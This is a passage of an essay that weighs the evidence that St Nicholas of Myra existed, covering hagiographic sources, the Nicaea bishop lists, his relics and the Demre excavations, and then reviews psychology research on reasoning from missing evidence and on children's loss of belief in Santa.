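|---|---|---|
| Story of the three officers | Before about 450 (Cioffari) or 460–580 (Anrich) | Up to 107, or 117–237 |
| Speech in praise of Nicholas, credited to Proclus of Constantinople | By 447, if Proclus wrote it | Up to 104 |
| Theodore the Lector's list of bishops at Nicaea | About 510–515, if nobody added Nicholas later | 167–172 |
| The emperor Justinian's church in Constantinople | 527–565 | 184–222 |
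| Life of Nicholas of Sion, a different man | About 564 | 221 |
| Quotation by Eustratius from a lost Life | About 583 | 240 |
| Life by Michael the Archimandrite | About 700 (Cioffari) or 814–843 (Anrich) | 357, or 471–500 |
| Speech in praise of Nicholas by Nicetas | Before 890 | Up to 547 |
| *Vita Compilata* | 860–975 | 517–632 |
| Life by Simeon Metaphrastes | 975–1000 | 632–657 |

The story of the three officers is probably the oldest. In it, the emperor Constantine sends the officers to deal with unrest in Phrygia, in what is now western Turkey, and a storm forces them to stop at Myra. There they see Nicholas prevent the execution of three innocent men. After the officers return to Constantinople, their enemies bribe Ablabius, a high official, to have them put to death. Nicholas, who is still alive and far away, appears to Constantine and Ablabius in dreams, and the officers go free.

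Estimates of when the story of Nicholas and the generals was written differ by up to two centuries. Atanassova, in *Multiple Translations and Their Context*, puts it in the fourth century, and St. Nicholas Center's *Stratelatis* puts it at around 400. A note in Roger Pearse's *Nicholas of Myra’s Miracle of the Generals* (2016) adds that Karl Meisen preferred the sixth century. The writer knew Myra's layout and a good deal about Constantine's reign. For example, two of the generals, Nepotianus and Ursus, share their names with men who served as consuls in 336 and 338.

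This knowledge is a fair reason to think that somebody local wrote the story fairly early. It is weaker evidence for the plot, because people can set an invented story in a real town, and a later writer could have found the names in a list of consuls. *La Praxis de stratelatis (BHG 1349z)* (Cioffari, 2022) describes the text as a political tract that became a saint's legend. If that is right, its author may have cared more about how rulers should treat accused men than about what happened in Myra.

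The churches are better evidence that people honoured Nicholas than that any particular story about him is true. The encyclopedia entry *Nicholas of Myra, St* cites the historian Procopius as a source for Justinian's church in Constantinople, hundreds of miles from Myra. Some accounts say that Theodosius II, who died in 450, ordered a church to Nicholas to be built in Myra.

Nicholas of Sion was an abbot in the hills near Myra who died in 564. He was apparently named after the bishop, but Greeks had used the name for centuries, so the name alone is weak evidence that the bishop existed. The abbot's Life is more useful because it mentions a visit to the bishop's tomb. The writer Jeremy Seal considers this tomb almost the only definite proof of the bishop's existence. It is good evidence but not proof, because people could have attached a famous name to an unknown grave in the preceding 220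 years.

### The lists from Nicaea

In 325, several hundred bishops met at Nicaea, in north-western Turkey, mainly to settle a dispute about whether Christ was fully divine. The original records are lost, and the lists of attendees come from later copies in several languages. Bart Ehrman's *Did St. Nicholas Actually Attend the Council of Nicaea?* notes that Nicholas is on the longest lists and missing from the shorter ones. Sanidopoulos (2012) counts eleven medieval copies, three of which include him, and one of those three is among the best.

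Somebody either added Nicholas to some lists or dropped him from others, and an addition seems more likely. Tradition came to hold that exactly 318 bishops had attended, and according to editorial commentary in a collection of documents about the council, quoted by Scriptural Mormonism (2025), several lists were adapted to reach that number. A copyist short of names would naturally think of a famous bishop.

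According to Ehrman's page, some lists may omit Nicholas because he was not one of the more influential participants. But lists of about 220 names include several assistant bishops from the countryside of Isauria, who ranked below the bishop of a city like Myra.

Theodore the Lector's list would be the best evidence that Nicholas attended the Council of Nicaea, because Theodore wrote less than two centuries later and scholars think well of his list. However, the manuscript dates from the thirteenth century. Cioffari accepts the entry for Nicholas as genuine, while Anrich thinks somebody added it after Nicetas had praised Nicholas for attending. If Anrich is right, the entry belongs near the bottom of the table.

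Michael the Archimandrite's Life, the earliest surviving full biography of Nicholas, apparently does not mention the Council of Nicaea. Michael wanted to glorify Nicholas, and attending the most famous church council would have helped, so he probably had not heard that Nicholas was there. This is evidence against the tradition that Nicholas attended, but only modest evidence, because Michael wrote at least 350 years after the bishop's death. Nicholas may well have stayed at home, as most bishops did, and his absence would hardly affect the case for his existence.

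### The other Nicholas

The later Lives draw heavily on one another. A writer named Methodius based his Life closely on Michael's, and John the Deacon translated Methodius's version into Latin around 880. When several of these Lives agree, they are usually repeating one source, much as several Bigfoot reports can have the same cause.

Some accounts also confuse the bishop with Nicholas of Sion, an abbot. St. Nicholas Center's *Vita Compilata* explains that the work of that name combined Michael's Life of the bishop with the Life of Nicholas of Sion. Simeon Metaphrastes drew on it for his own version, which became the standard one. As a result, the bishop was credited with some of the abbot's miracles, including the raising of a dead sailor named Ammonius. His supposed pilgrimage to the Holy Land may have the same origin, because Nicholas of Sion travelled to Jerusalem twice.

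In 1751 N. C. Falcone went further and argued that the bishop was only a confused memory of the abbot. A. Blom, who compiled the list that Pearse reproduces, thinks Falcone's reasoning was sloppy. The dates also count against his argument, since the abbot's own Life mentions the tomb of an earlier Nicholas, and Justinian was building a church to Saint Nicholas while the abbot was probably still alive. Falcone was right that the two men's stories had been mixed together, but that only shows that many details about the bishop are wrong.

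### When silence is evidence

An argument from silence is the inference that a person did not exist or an event did not happen because surviving writings do not mention it. The French historians Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos distrusted such arguments because so many documents have been lost. In their 1898 manual, they accepted them mainly when a writer who knew every fact of a certain kind had set out to record them all, or when the fact was so important that the writer could hardly have described the period without it.

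In 1966 the philosopher John Lange gave similar conditions. He required a surviving document whose author meant to list all events of a given kind and would not have overlooked the one in question. Few ancient documents meet this standard. The philosopher Timothy McGrew later analysed the argument in terms of probability, which allows silence to be weak evidence even when it is not proof.

A mention of Nicholas could reach us only if a writer knew of him, wrote about him, and left a text that survived. The detection probability is therefore

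P(knew) × P(wrote, if the writer knew) × P(survived, if the writer wrote)

A product of probabilities is low if any one of them is low. The clergy of Myra must have known their own bishop and almost certainly wrote his name down. But the chance that any of their papers would survive until now may be only 1 percent, so the lack of such records is almost no evidence that Nicholas didn't exist.

Athanasius of Alexandria is a better witness, because he knew many bishops and much of his writing survives. But he wrote mostly about his own quarrels and had little reason to name a bishop who took no part in them. Suppose that, if Nicholas existed, there was an 80 percent chance that Athanasius knew of him, a 10 percent chance that he would then have named him, and a 90 percent chance that the passage would have survived. The chance of a surviving mention would then be about 7 percent, so the lack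 of one multiplies the odds that Nicholas existed by only 0.93.

The historian Eusebius attended the Council of Nicaea and wrote about it, but he described most of the bishops by where they came from, without naming them. His account would probably be the same whether or not Nicholas was there.

A rough count of other bishops helps to check these guesses. By a common estimate, the eastern half of the empire had about 1,000 bishops in 325. The shorter Nicaea lists name around 220, or about one in five. Allowing for turnover, perhaps 2,000 men held office in the East during the thirty or so years when Nicholas might have served. Other councils and surviving letters add more names. If these sources name about 500 bishops in total, one in four left any trace from his lifetime, usually just a name and a town.

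The figure of 500 is a guess, but the lists are clearly incomplete. A modern reconstruction of the Nicaea list has only two bishops from Cyprus, while Athanasius names twelve from the island who endorsed the decisions of another council in about 343.

If Nicholas existed and the chance of a surviving mention was 25 percent, the silence about him multiplies the odds that he existed by 0.75. Someone who began at even odds should lower the probability to 43 percent. Myra was an important port, so its bishop might have been easier to notice than most. Even if the chance of a surviving mention was 50 percent, the probability would fall only to 33 percent.

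The later evidence can easily outweigh this. Suppose the tomb and the early churches together are five times more probable if the bishop was real than if people invented him. The 43 percent then rises to 79 percent, and the 33 percent to 71 percent. Five may be too low, because it would have been hard to invent a bishop for a city with its own clergy and local memories.

### The man and the miracles

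Most writers on Nicholas accept that he was a bishop but disagree about the rest. The encyclopedia entry *Nicholas of Myra, St* says there is no other trustworthy evidence about his life. *Nicolaus, Bishop of Myra*, in Wace's *Dictionary of Early Christian Biography*, allows that the traditional account of his deeds may contain some history among the legends.

A document can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. Suppose a historian gives a 20 percent chance to the claim that Nicholas talked a governor out of executing three men, and thinks the story of the officers is five times as probable if he did as if he didn't. The story then raises the probability to 56 percent. It is much less probable to begin with that Nicholas deliberately appeared in two men's dreams, for the reasons that apply to any testimony about a marvel. The story is also weaker evidence for this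 claim, because Christians told stories about saints partly to show God's power and would probably have included a marvel whether or not one had happened.

Eusebius's silence is also stronger evidence against the dreams than against the bishop's existence. Eusebius admired Constantine and wrote a biography of him, which reports a vision that the emperor said he had seen before a battle. A dream in which a bishop saved three innocent officers would have suited that book well. Eusebius might not have heard of it, but he had far more reason to mention it than to mention an ordinary bishop in Lycia.

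Removing the miracles from a story leaves ordinary events that still need their own evidence. In another story, Nicholas persuades sailors to leave some of the emperor's grain in Myra during a famine, and when they reach Constantinople their cargo weighs as much as before. Without the miracle the story is believable, but people can invent believable stories too.

The most famous story, which helped give rise to the gift-bringer, contains no miracle. Nicholas secretly throws gold through a window at night so that a poor man can provide dowries for his three daughters, who might otherwise have to become prostitutes. The story first appears in Michael's Life, at least 350 years after the bishop's death.

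The theologian Adam English thinks the story of Nicholas helping a poor father and his daughters has a historical core, partly because nobody told a similar story about any other Christian saint. But a similar story was told about Apollonius of Tyana, a pagan philosopher from the same part of the world, who gave money to a poor father. The historian Jona Lendering replies that the motives differ, because Apollonius pitied the father while Nicholas wanted to save the daughters, a concern Lendering considers typical of fourth-century Christians. This is some support for an early origin, but Christians could have adapted the older story to suit their values.

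The story that Nicholas lost his temper at Nicaea and slapped a heretic first appears in the fourteenth century, about 1,000 years after the council. Lendering also defends this story, arguing that admirers would not have invented something so embarrassing, but many medieval Christians would have enjoyed hearing that a saint had hit a heretic.

### The bones in Bari and Venice

In 1087 sailors from Bari broke open a tomb in the church at Myra and took most of the larger bones. English, in National Geographic's *Where's Santa buried?* (2017), is fairly confident that these are the bishop's bones, though he accepts that others can contest the identification. He is confident partly because the people who moved the bones documented the journey in detail. Their records are good evidence of where the bones came from, but much weaker evidence of whose body had lain in the tomb for the previous seven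 centuries.

Luigi Martino, a professor of anatomy in Bari, examined the bones in 1953 and 1957, when builders were repairing the crypt. According to St. Nicholas Center's *Anatomical Examination of the Bari Relics*, they belonged to one man, over 70 years old and about 1.67 metres tall. This fits the tradition, which the examination could have contradicted, for instance by finding that the bones were a young woman's. The same account links the man's severe arthritis to years in damp prisons, where Nicholas supposedly suffered for his faith, but arthritis is also common in old men who were never imprisoned.

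Venetians took more bones from Myra in about 1100. In September 1992 experts opened the chest in Venice that bore Nicholas's name. Martino (1994) recounts in *St. Nicholas* that they found much of the skeletons of a man and a woman, half of a small boy's jaw and a heap of whitish fragments. They declared that Venice had no relics of Nicholas.

The church authorities then invited Martino, who decided that the white fragments were the missing parts of the Bari skeleton. He suggested that a sailor from Bari had crushed them by stepping into the tomb, and that the monks of Myra had later hidden them in a chest belonging to a family. Two writers described the sailor climbing in, in accounts written soon after the raid, which gives the first suggestion some support. Martino gives no independent evidence that the monks hid the fragments.

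The match itself is stronger evidence. If the Venice fragments came from somebody else, some of them should duplicate bones already in Bari. In 2004, a pathologist ruled out another set of supposed relics because they duplicated parts of the Bari skeleton and came from a much younger person, according to St. Nicholas Center's *St. Nicholas in the Antalya Museum*. But Martino himself described the Venice fragments as shapeless, so duplicates would be easy to miss.

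### A bone of the right age

In December 2017 Tom Higham and Georges Kazan of Oxford announced that they had radiocarbon-dated a supposed relic of Nicholas to the fourth century. University of Oxford's *Could ancient bones suggest Santa was real?* (2017) describes the test, which needed only a tiny sample. The relic was a pelvis fragment owned by a priest in Illinois, and it had come from Lyon, in France, rather than directly from Bari or Venice. The skeleton in Bari has only the upper part of the left pelvis and the Illinois fragment is from the lower part, so both could come from the same man.

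Higham said that science could prove that the bone was not the saint's but could not prove that it was. The fourth-century date is still some evidence that the bone is genuine, because many relics turn out to be too recent and this one might have too. If a genuine relic had a 95 percent chance of giving a fourth-century date and a false one had a 20 percent chance, someone who had thought the bone had a 10 percent chance of being genuine should raise that to about 35 percent.

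The date can't identify whose bone it is, because many other people died at about the same time. If 10,000 people lived in and around Myra and 300 of them died each year, there were 30,000 deaths there in the fourth century alone. The university's statement also says that people have venerated the bone for almost 1,700 years, but radiocarbon dating shows only roughly when the person died, and people could have begun to call the bone a relic centuries later.

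Kazan proposed comparing DNA from the relics. A match would show that the bones in Illinois, Bari and Venice came from one man, which would make the accounts of how they were divided more credible. Researchers would need other evidence to show that the man was Nicholas, such as DNA from a relative, but nobody has identified one.

### Tombs at Demre

Some archaeologists in Turkey doubt that the bishop's bones ever left Myra, now the town of Demre. In 2017 scans revealed a hollow space beneath the floor of the town's St. Nicholas Church. National Geographic's *St. Nicholas Church in Antalya* (2017) reports that sceptics thought it was only hollow earth. In Atlas Obscura's *Where in the World Are Santa Claus’s Bones?*, a researcher on the project said it was too early to call the space a tomb. She also thought that the bones in Italy might belong to another priest.

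In 2022 archaeologists reached the floor of the fourth-century church. One of them thought that Nicholas's tomb had originally stood below a fresco of Jesus (*Possible Burial Place of St. Nicholas Uncovered in Turkey*, Archaeology, 2022). Two years later a team led by Ebru Fatma Fındık found a limestone sarcophagus, about two metres long, in a building beside the church courtyard. The Jerusalem Post reported that the team had uncovered only the lid and a small part of the trough. In January 2025 Fındık told TRT World that the sarcophagus appeared to fit the burial customs of the time (*Discovery at Antalya church may reveal St. Nicholas’s final resting place*, 2025).

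Many other people's sarcophagi would fit that description, and other Christians would have wanted to be buried in a famous saint's church. Fındık told HeritageDaily (2024) that her biggest hope was to find an inscription. A fourth-century inscription naming Bishop Nicholas would be far better evidence than the right date or kind of stone. A label from a later century would be much weaker evidence, since the chest in Venice also had his name on it and contained the bones of at least three other people.

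## Experiments on how adults and children reason from missing evidence

Archaeologists learn to ask what they should expect to find in a trench before concluding anything from an empty one. Psychologists have tested whether people without that training reason similarly, mostly by asking them how convincing they find short arguments. Adults usually adjust their beliefs in the right direction when evidence is missing, but it is less clear whether they do so by the right amount. Children are harder to study because schools worry that asking them whether Santa Claus exists will make them doubt it.

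### Drugs, ghosts and library books

Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, held that the textbook examples of this argument are weak but have nothing wrong with their form. To test their theory, they gave people dialogues in which one character tries to convince another of something, such as that a drug has no side effects. Participants found arguments more convincing when somebody had found an effect rather than failed to find one, when there had been 50 tests rather than one, and when the listener already leaned towards the conclusion.

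People are often right to give positive findings more weight than missing evidence. Suppose a drug has an even chance of being toxic, and a test detects 70 percent of toxic drugs while giving a false alarm for only 5 percent of safe ones. A toxic reaction makes the drug 93 percent likely to be toxic, while a clean result makes it only 76 percent likely to be safe. Three independent clean results would make it 97 percent likely to be safe, so people are also right to care about the number of tests.

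Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, repeated the experiment with 73 students and staff at Cardiff University and four new topics. In one dialogue, Adam either is "fairly convinced" or only "sort of" believes that privatising public transport is beneficial. Brenda offers him another reason, which comes from either a research body or some passers-by on television. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how convinced Adam should now be.

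| What varied | Average rating, stronger version | Average rating, weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the source | 5.58 | 3.21 |
| Listener's starting belief | 4.47 | 4.32 |
| Positive or negative conclusion | 4.53 | 4.27 |

All three differences were in the direction the theory predicts, but only the first was large. The ratings can't be probabilities, because the average was below the middle of the scale even though Adam already leaned towards the conclusion and then heard another reason to accept it. Participants may have been judging how good Brenda's reason was. Also, a research body that says privatisation is not beneficial has reported a conclusion, so this experiment reveals more about trust in sources than about failed searches.

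Unlike the argument about the drug, "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" uses missing evidence to conclude that something does exist. Hahn and colleagues show that even this kind of argument can be good. Suppose someone organising a staff picnic tells you that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. This tells you nothing about Smith if nobody has replied yet, but if everyone has replied, you can be sure he is coming.

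In a second experiment, 72 students rated similar arguments about a book in a library catalogue, a train in a timetable, a procedure in a patient's hospital notes and a secret treaty in newspaper archives. On every topic, students found both kinds of argument from missing evidence less convincing than a record that stated the conclusion. For the library, they gave 6.16 out of 10 to the argument that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue did not list it as absent, but only 4.0 to the argument that it was missing because the catalogue did not list it as present. The students may have been thinking of catalogues that mark books as out on loan.

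The strength of an argument from missing evidence depends on how complete the record is. Psychologists and philosophers call this completeness epistemic closure. Hahn and Oaksford (2007) extended their theory to other supposed fallacies in *The rationality of informal argumentation*. In their version for incomplete records, a record can confirm a claim, contradict it or contain nothing about it. Finding nothing is evidence about the claim only if that result is more or less likely when the claim is true than when it is false.

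Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, trace the weakness of the ghost argument to our poor ability to detect ghosts and our low prior for them. Without a good way of detecting ghosts, people could hardly prove that there are none. Suppose they would have had a 1 percent chance of proving it by now if it were true. The lack of a proof then multiplies the odds that ghosts exist by 1/0.99, or about 1.01. Some philosophers object that the argument unfairly shifts the burden of proof. Hahn and colleagues reply that this only labels the argument as bad, since missing evidence is sometimes an adequate reason. They are right that the objection doesn't explain why the evidence is weak, although a rule about who must speak first can still be useful in a debate.

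### Noticing what is missing

In these dialogues, a character states that nobody has found the evidence, so participants don't have to notice its absence themselves. In a Sherlock Holmes story, a police inspector overlooks the significance of a dog not barking at an intruder. Cherubini, Rusconi and colleagues tested whether people make the same mistake when present and absent clues compete, in *Missing the dog that failed to bark in the nighttime* (2013).

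In one experiment, 126 students in Milan worked on 18 problems about two decks of 100 cards. Each card carried some of the letters B, C, D, F and G, and a table showed how common each letter was in each deck. The students learned which letters were on a card and which were missing, but not which deck the card came from. They then said which deck was the more likely source, or that the two were equally likely.

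If 80 cards in the first deck have a B and only 20 in the second do, a card with a B favours the first deck by 4 to 1. A card without a B favours the second deck by the same ratio, so the letter's absence is as informative as its presence. In every problem, the letters on the card favoured one deck and the missing letters favoured the other.

When the letters on the card pointed to the right deck, students chose it 60 to 68 percent of the time, depending on the version of the experiment. When the missing letters pointed to it, they chose it only 24 to 33 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing among three answers. Students still made this mistake in the two versions that stated directly how many cards lacked each letter. Those who relied most on the letters they could see tended to be more confident.

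The habit may come from ordinary life, where most features are rare. If 10 cards in one deck have a certain letter and only one in the other does, seeing the letter favours the first deck by 10 to 1, while not seeing it favours the second by only 1.1 to 1, so someone who ignored missing letters would lose little information. Doctors may do better than the students did. Cherubini and colleagues cite a 1981 study in a real clinic that found no significant tendency to underrate absent symptoms, though the absent symptoms there may have occurred alongside informative present ones.

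People can also learn from an event that keeps failing to happen. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (Hsu, Horng and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments in which people judged whether a missing event was a coincidence or part of a pattern. Suppose something normally happens on half of all days. The chance of six days without it is about 1 in 64, so one should suspect that it has stopped. Six days without it would not be unusual if it normally happened on one day in 20, because the chance would then be 74 percent. Participants made this kind of distinction, and a simple Bayesian model matched their judgements.

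What people infer from missing examples also depends on how they think the examples were chosen. Hsu and Griffiths (2016), in *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, taught adults artificial languages. If a teacher picks typical correct sentences, a construction that never appears is probably wrong, but if the sentences come from elsewhere and the teacher only marks them right or wrong, the construction may never have come up. Adults could treat its absence as evidence or not, depending on how the researchers presented the task.

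So people can use missing evidence well when the task makes the absence obvious, but they give it too little weight when something visible competes for their attention. A person who reads thousands of Bigfoot reports, and hears nothing about the walks on which nobody saw Bigfoot, is closer to the second situation.

### Faint praise and silent politicians

A weak compliment can damage someone's reputation, which seems to contradict Bayes' theorem, since evidence in a person's favour should never lower our opinion of them. In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) attribute the damage to what the compliment leaves out. If a maths teacher writes only that a pupil is punctual, the reader infers that the pupil has no talent for maths, because the teacher would surely have mentioned it.

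In one experiment, 95 Cardiff students rated from 0 to 100 whether a university should accept an applicant named James to study mathematics. They then read that James was "punctual, and always did his best to look smart". This remark lowered the average rating when it was all his maths teacher said, but raised it when the teacher had first praised his mathematical ability. It had no reliable effect when it came from a tutor who saw James once a term, because the tutor might know nothing about his maths.

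The students also estimated how likely the referee was to call James a good mathematician, call him a bad one or say nothing about it, both if he was good and if he wasn't. Harris and colleagues used Bayes' theorem to predict each student's final rating from these estimates and the student's first rating. The predictions correlated with the actual ratings at 0.43, which they call a good fit. But a correlation of 0.43 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation, and some of the agreement probably arises because the prediction and the final rating both depend on the first rating.

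A correlation also can't show whether people react strongly enough. Suppose the teacher would fail to mention James's talent 10 percent of the time if he had it, and would not mention any talent 80 percent of the time if he lacked it. Someone who first thought James had a 58 percent chance of being talented should lower that estimate to 15 percent. The students' average rating fell by less than 8 points. They may have thought teachers were less likely to mention a student's talent than in this invented example, or they may have given the silence too little weight. They were also rating whether to admit James, which depends on more than his talent.

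According to *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023), a longer 2013 article by Harris and colleagues showed that people revise their beliefs after silence in proportion to the predicted likelihood ratios. In their own first study, Young, Madsen and Yousefi asked 325 people in Britain about a politician who ignores a question about a confidential report on the government's tax reforms. The politician is either the finance minister or a very junior member, and is asked either in parliament, where lying is illegal, or in the street.

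Silence on whether the reforms had made the nation richer lowered people's confidence that they had, while silence on whether the reforms had increased the national debt made people more inclined to think so. Both effects were stronger for the minister, who should know the answer, and in parliament, where a false answer would be risky. Another 49 people estimated how biased, well informed and constrained such politicians would be. A probability model that used these estimates to predict the first group's judgements explained 98 percent of the variation among the eight average ratings.

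Such a close match doesn't prove that anyone calculated. A person could get similar answers from a rule of thumb, such as "if he knows and won't say it, it probably isn't true". Averages can also match a model that describes none of the individuals, and here the estimates and the ratings came from different people. Hahn and colleagues say their theory describes the problem people are solving, and that psychologists still need a theory of the mental steps people use to solve it.

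### When children stop believing in Santa

Parents can be in the politician's position when a child asks whether Santa is real. They may want the child to believe it but dislike telling a direct lie. In a 1994 study, parents said they moved from a plain yes to more evasive answers as their children got older. A child who reasoned like the adults in the politician study would take the evasion as a hint that Santa isn't real.

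Belief in Santa seems to peak at around age four and decline by eight, according to KNKX (2013). *The child's pantheon*, which compares belief in real and imaginary figures, also finds a shift between seven and nine. The paper suggests that belief may collapse once doubts pass some threshold, but its model assumed a steady decline, and testing the idea would require following the same children for years.

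*Debunking the Santa myth* (2024) describes interviews with 48 children aged 6 to 15 and 44 of their parents, and a second study of 383 adults. In both studies, people stopped believing in Santa at about age eight on average, but the age varied widely. Most participants said that other people's testimony had contributed to their disbelief, and some mentioned something they had seen or worked out.

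Earlier interviews had a different result. In 1994 Anderson and Prentice asked children aged 9 to 12 how they had learned the truth about Santa. Most said they had discovered it for themselves, and few said somebody had told them outright. The two results may be compatible, because a girl who hears a classmate laugh at Santa and then finds the presents in a wardrobe could truthfully say that she heard it from someone or that she found out herself.

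Both studies depend on memory. A 15-year-old who stopped believing at eight is describing something that happened seven years earlier, and many adults are recalling events from decades ago. Families also retell these stories, which can change them. Missing evidence may be especially easy to forget, since a child is much more likely to remember finding a receipt than all the Christmas Eves when they heard no hooves on the roof.

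### The Candy Witch

Parents who hang up stockings and leave out food for Santa supply signs of him that would otherwise be missing. Children whose parents do this, or say outright that imaginary visitors are real, are more likely to believe in them. But these families may differ in other ways, and nearly every child also hears about Santa outside the home. Researchers have found belief in him even among American children in Jewish and fundamentalist Christian households that did not encourage it.

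Jacqueline Woolley, Elizabeth Boerger and Arthur Markman avoided part of this problem by inventing a being that no child had heard of. In an experiment published in 2004, adults told children aged three to five about the Candy Witch, who takes Halloween candy and leaves a toy in its place. After Halloween, most of the children said they believed in her, according to *The Candy Witch*, an online account of the study. The believers varied in how sure they were.

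Shtulman and Yoo (2015) review this research in *Children's understanding of physical possibility constrains their belief in Santa Claus* and note that children were more likely to believe in the Candy Witch if their parents had staged a visit. They cite a second Candy Witch study, from 2009, for the same point. It was reasonable for the visited children to believe in her, just as presents are fair evidence for Santa until a child learns that parents pretend.

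The experiment doesn't show how children respond when an expected visitor fails to come. In the script, the witch "only goes to the houses of kids who want her to come", so a child whose parents had not invited her had no reason to expect a toy, and finding none was not evidence against her existence. To test this, researchers would have to invite the witch but leave no toy, disappointing the children, and then see how many stopped believing in her.

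Staged evidence may do more to start a belief than to prolong it. Anderson and Prentice found no correlation between the number of Santa customs parents had started and the age at which their children stopped believing in Santa, although the parents' general attitude made a modest difference.

### Narrow chimneys

Shtulman and Yoo wanted to know whether children come to doubt Santa because they learn what is physically possible. They first looked at emails that children had sent to a Santa website. Of the 19 questions from children aged four to six, 3 asked how he manages something extraordinary, such as getting down a chimney, compared with 12 of the 26 questions from children aged seven to nine. The rest mostly asked for details, such as how tall the North Pole is. Parents may have helped write the emails, so Shtulman and Yoo then tested 47 children aged three to nine in southern California.

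The children suggested questions for a letter to Santa and explained how he performs five of his feats. They also said whether ten strange events could happen in real life. Five of the events were impossible, such as walking through a wall, and five were improbable, such as finding an alligator under the bed. Children of all ages mostly rejected the impossible events. The youngest accepted two of the five improbable ones on average, while the eight- and nine-year-olds accepted about four.

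The children who distinguished the two kinds of event best also offered more explanations of Santa's feats, even after the researchers allowed for age. One said that Santa has cameras all around the world, and another that he takes off his jacket to fit down the chimney. These children also asked more questions about how Santa does things, but that link disappeared after allowing for age, so it could be due to anything else that changes as children grow up.

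The study offers rather indirect evidence about disbelief. Every child in it seemed to believe in Santa, and between 83 and 96 percent accepted each of his feats. The schools did not want the researchers to ask about belief directly, so the researchers measured curiosity and inventiveness instead. WWNO's *Santa Clues* (2014) adds that the study is correlational, so it can't show that a better grasp of physics causes doubt. An explanation such as the cameras could even protect the belief by answering an objection before it becomes serious, as an invisible workshop does.

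### Missing evidence, impossible feats or testimony

The psychologist Paul Harris and his colleagues proposed in 2006 that children give up Santa when the testimony around them changes, and that improved reasoning has little to do with it. Shtulman and Yoo object that everyone who talks to a child would have to change their story at the same age, but one older sibling or a few classmates can start a doubt. Their stronger objection is that if belief depended only on testimony, a child whose family and friends kept up the story would never stop believing it.

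*When children can explain why they believe a claim* reports an experiment with about 170 children in which older children were more sceptical of a surprising claim. But age accounted for only about 16 percent of the variation, so differences in what children have heard and seen could explain much of the rest.

Children may also hide their doubts. *The Quest for Truth* (2025) describes an experiment in which some children tested a surprising claim and found that it was false. When asked, 43 percent of those who had met one kind of experimenter still endorsed the claim, as did 29 percent of those who had met another kind. A child who has stopped believing in Santa has more reason to keep quiet than these children did, because the parents are enjoying the game and the child may fear losing the presents.

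Most children probably stop believing for a mixture of reasons, as Shtulman and Yoo conclude. Testimony is the best-supported common cause, because most people in the 2024 studies mentioned it. Impossible feats are also a plausible cause. The role of missing evidence is harder to judge, because none of these studies measured whether children noticed that an expected sign had not appeared. Researchers could learn more by following the same children over the years as their belief fades, and recording what they had heard, what they expected to find and what they found.

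Some children run their own tests. Shtulman and Yoo describe a mother who thought her son believed in Santa until she found a note he had written on the back of some wrapping paper: "If Santa uses this paper, Mom is Santa!" If she wrapped the presents, that paper was quite likely to turn up under the tree, whereas Santa would probably bring his own. Before Christmas morning, the boy had worked out what to expect in each case. Different paper would have been only weak evidence for Santa, since his mother might have bought more than one roll.
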